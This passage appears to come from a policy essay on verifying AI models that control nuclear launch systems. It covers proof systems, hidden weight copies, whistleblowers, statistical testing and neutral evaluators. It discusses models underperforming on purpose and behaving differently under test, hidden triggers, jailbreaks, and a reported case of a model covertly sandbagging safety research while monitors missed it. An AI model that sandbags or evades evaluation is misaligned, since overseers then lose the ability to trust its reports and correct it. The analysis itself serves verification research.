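| **Size of a proof** | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| **What a proof covers by default** | The next token | The whole reply |
| **Hides the weights** | Yes | No |

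The figure of 71 to 93 comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). The two time ratios use different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

These costs would seriously burden a chatbot company but would be minor for a government with a single missile system. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove a request of 4,096 tokens, at a cost of 6.4 cents. If the missile system handled one such request a minute, a year of proofs would cost about $34,000, and two graphics processors could keep up.

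Sable's proofs, however, are unsuitable for a secret model. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak the model's weights, which would take two weeks at one proof a minute. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs, which would last about 16 months at one batch a minute.

Another problem is that the proofs apply to a modified version of the model, not the original. Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which gives slightly different results. Sable's version gives the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. FlashProve's differs from the original in 6.8 per cent of cases on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. An owner can avoid the mismatch by using the whole-number version in practice, as Solberg intends, though this loses some accuracy.

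Song points out that even an honest owner who keeps using the original will sometimes be unable to produce a proof. These failures depend on hidden values inside the model, so repeated failures gradually leak information about those values.

Song's own system leaves the original model unchanged and proves only a random sample of its calculations, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. This check may be enough to deter a company from secretly using a cheaper model, which would get nearly all of the computation wrong. The limit is much too loose for a promise that one bad output could break. Lowering it to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, which takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

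Song also notes that the proof shows that the owner has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine carried it out. As with the proofs about a retaliation machine, a different system could be controlling the missiles. Only secure hardware at the launcher, or an inspector who traces the cables, could rule that out.

### Hidden copies and the people who know about them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a state declares and making sure it has declared everything. The paper describes six layers that could each do both jobs if fully developed. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two more attach equipment to existing chips, one with taps that read the data passing between them and the other with sensors that measure things like power use. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower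 programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues designed these layers for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A launch system could run on far fewer, so its owner could more easily hide an unapproved copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a few closely guarded data centres, so that inspectors know where every copy is. They also recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see too much. But a model that controls missiles may have to be on such a site.

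People can reveal things that hardware can't detect, such as a second set of weights in a safe or an order to replace the model in a crisis. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year. Inspectors would interview staff in neutral territory with guarantees of safety, and whistleblowers might receive asylum. Yarynich's account of Perimeter shows how much one insider can reveal. But Baker and colleagues warn that how well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A few trusted engineers could replace a file of weights without telling anyone else.

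The published estimates of when each tool could be ready are as follows:

| Tool | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Whistleblower programmes and interviews** | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| **Secure processor and enclosure for existing chips** | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| **Comparing hashes of weights in secure hardware** | 1–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| **Attested running of models** | 2–3 years | Ansari |
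| **Test results with cryptographic attestation** | 5–10 years | Ansari |
| **Zero-knowledge proofs of outputs** | 5–10 years | Ansari |
| **Agreements on how a model will behave** | "1–100? years" | Scher and Thiergart |

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in 2024 and Ansari in 2026. All are rough judgements, and the new proof systems have already made one look too pessimistic. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the technical layers until substantial further research is done, including attempts by friendly experts to defeat them.

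### Keeping the promise in untested situations

The first three links concern which model is running, and the fourth concerns whether that model will keep its promise. Better hardware and proofs can strengthen the first three but do little for the fourth. Suppose a rival is 95 per cent sure of each of the first three links and, if they hold, 50 per cent sure of the fourth. Its overall confidence is about 43 per cent, and certainty about the first three would raise that only to 50 per cent.

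Tests provide some evidence of how a model will behave. If inspectors run 3,000 simulated crises and the model never strikes first, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it would strike first in fewer than one in a thousand crises of the same kind. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a first strike. Both results apply only if real crises resemble the simulated ones. Nobody has a record of real nuclear wars to draw examples from, and the most dangerous crisis may be one that neither side imagined.

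A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Scher and Thiergart say that current tests can't assess a model's propensity, or what it tends to do rather than what it can do. They add that developers, or models themselves, may deliberately underperform, and that ruling this out may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. An owner could also train the model to change its behaviour in response to a hidden trigger, which inspectors might not find.

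A recent case shows how hard such differences are to notice. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of graded items when the work was presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent when presented as research into making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, and the company did not find the exact cause, even though it had far more access to its own model than a foreign inspector would have.

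Checking the training helps only a little. Repeating part of it could show that the owner trained the model on an agreed rule against first strikes, but not that the model learned the rule as intended. Carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, can also cause a model to violate its rules. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state could jailbreak its own model to break an agreement.

The owner may not need a jailbreak, because it controls the model's inputs. It could feed the model false radar data showing enemy missiles already on their way. The model would then launch as if retaliating, and it would still pass every check. As with a retaliation machine, the rival would have to verify the sensors too.

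The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a first strike. Aarne and Petrie consider whether states could verify that drones would refuse to take part in attacks, perhaps because the AI controlling them could distinguish offence from defence. They call this "among the most speculative ideas in this report". They also ask whether a strike on weapons in an enemy's territory could still count as defensive. If one government would allow its system to destroy missiles being fuelled for launch and the other would call that a first strike, perfect verification of the model would not settle the dispute.

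Mathematical proof might eventually replace some testing. Research on "provably safe AI" aims to prove that a system will stay within a formal specification. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this research could take 3 to 15 years to produce usable methods. The specification would still need a formal definition of a first strike.

A more practical approach is to limit what the model can do. The owner could route the model's launch orders through a short program that blocks every order unless someone enters a code. Inspectors can understand a short program much better than billions of weights. The owner would then be promising human control, and the rival would have to verify that a person really enters the code.

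### What testing gives away

Every test also shows the rival something about how the model responds. A rival with the weights could run the model privately as often as it liked, searching for inputs that make the model overlook a real attack or mistake a harmless event for one. The owner would have no record of the search. A rival that can only send queries would have to search more slowly, and the owner could see its queries, but it could still find weaknesses if the number of queries were unlimited.

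Enough testing to reassure an inspector is also enough to find a weakness to exploit. Suppose one crisis scenario in 100,000 fools the model. An inspector who runs 1,000 random scenarios has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, which protects the owner. But if all 1,000 tests find no failures, the inspector can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, and running that many would give the inspector about a 95 per cent chance of finding a scenario that fools the model. A hostile inspector would have a better chance by choosing scenarios deliberately instead of at random.

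Rationing queries therefore protects the owner by giving the rival weaker evidence. It works better if both sides choose questions that test the promise. A rival that fears a first strike needs to test the model in crises where no attack has occurred. It doesn't need to learn how the model recognises a real attack, which would help it most in disabling retaliation. Even the permitted tests would show how much provocation the model tolerates. A rival could then take what it wanted in steps too small to trigger a response, as it could with any known threshold.

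An agreed test set limits what the rival can ask, but an owner who knows the questions can train the model to pass them. To prevent this, the owner can publish the hash of its weights before the two sides draw questions at random from a large pool. Any later change to the weights would alter the hash. The pool must be realistic and varied, or the model may learn to recognise the style of a test. A rival that keeps receiving detailed answers will also learn more with each new version of the model.

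Neutral evaluators could see the answers and keep them from the rival. Scher and Thiergart describe tests inside secure hardware or a data centre that both sides trust:

1. Both sides inspect the test program and approve it.
2. The owner supplies its weights in encrypted form, and the hardware confirms their hash.
3. The rival supplies its questions, which the owner can't see.
4. The program runs the tests and releases only the agreed result, such as whether the model passed.

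If the model fails, the evaluators could tell the owner why, so the owner could repair the flaw before the rival found it. This would make extensive testing much less dangerous. But the facility would hold the weights and a list of the model's weaknesses, which would make it an extremely valuable target for spies. Scher and Thiergart warn that building such a facility could take years of collaboration, because any of its many hardware suppliers might have added a backdoor. They note that thorough tests may also require access to the model's internal workings, or permission to retrain it, which would expose even more to the evaluators.

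They suggest that an AI system could eventually act as the evaluator, examining the model in secret and reporting only its conclusion. They estimate that this is one to four years away, provided that such systems become capable and trustworthy enough. The evaluator would have to resist jailbreaks, including any that the owner had built into the model's answers. Before relying on its verdict, both governments would need to know which weights the evaluator was running, whether those weights produced the report, and how the evaluator would behave when a model tried to deceive it.
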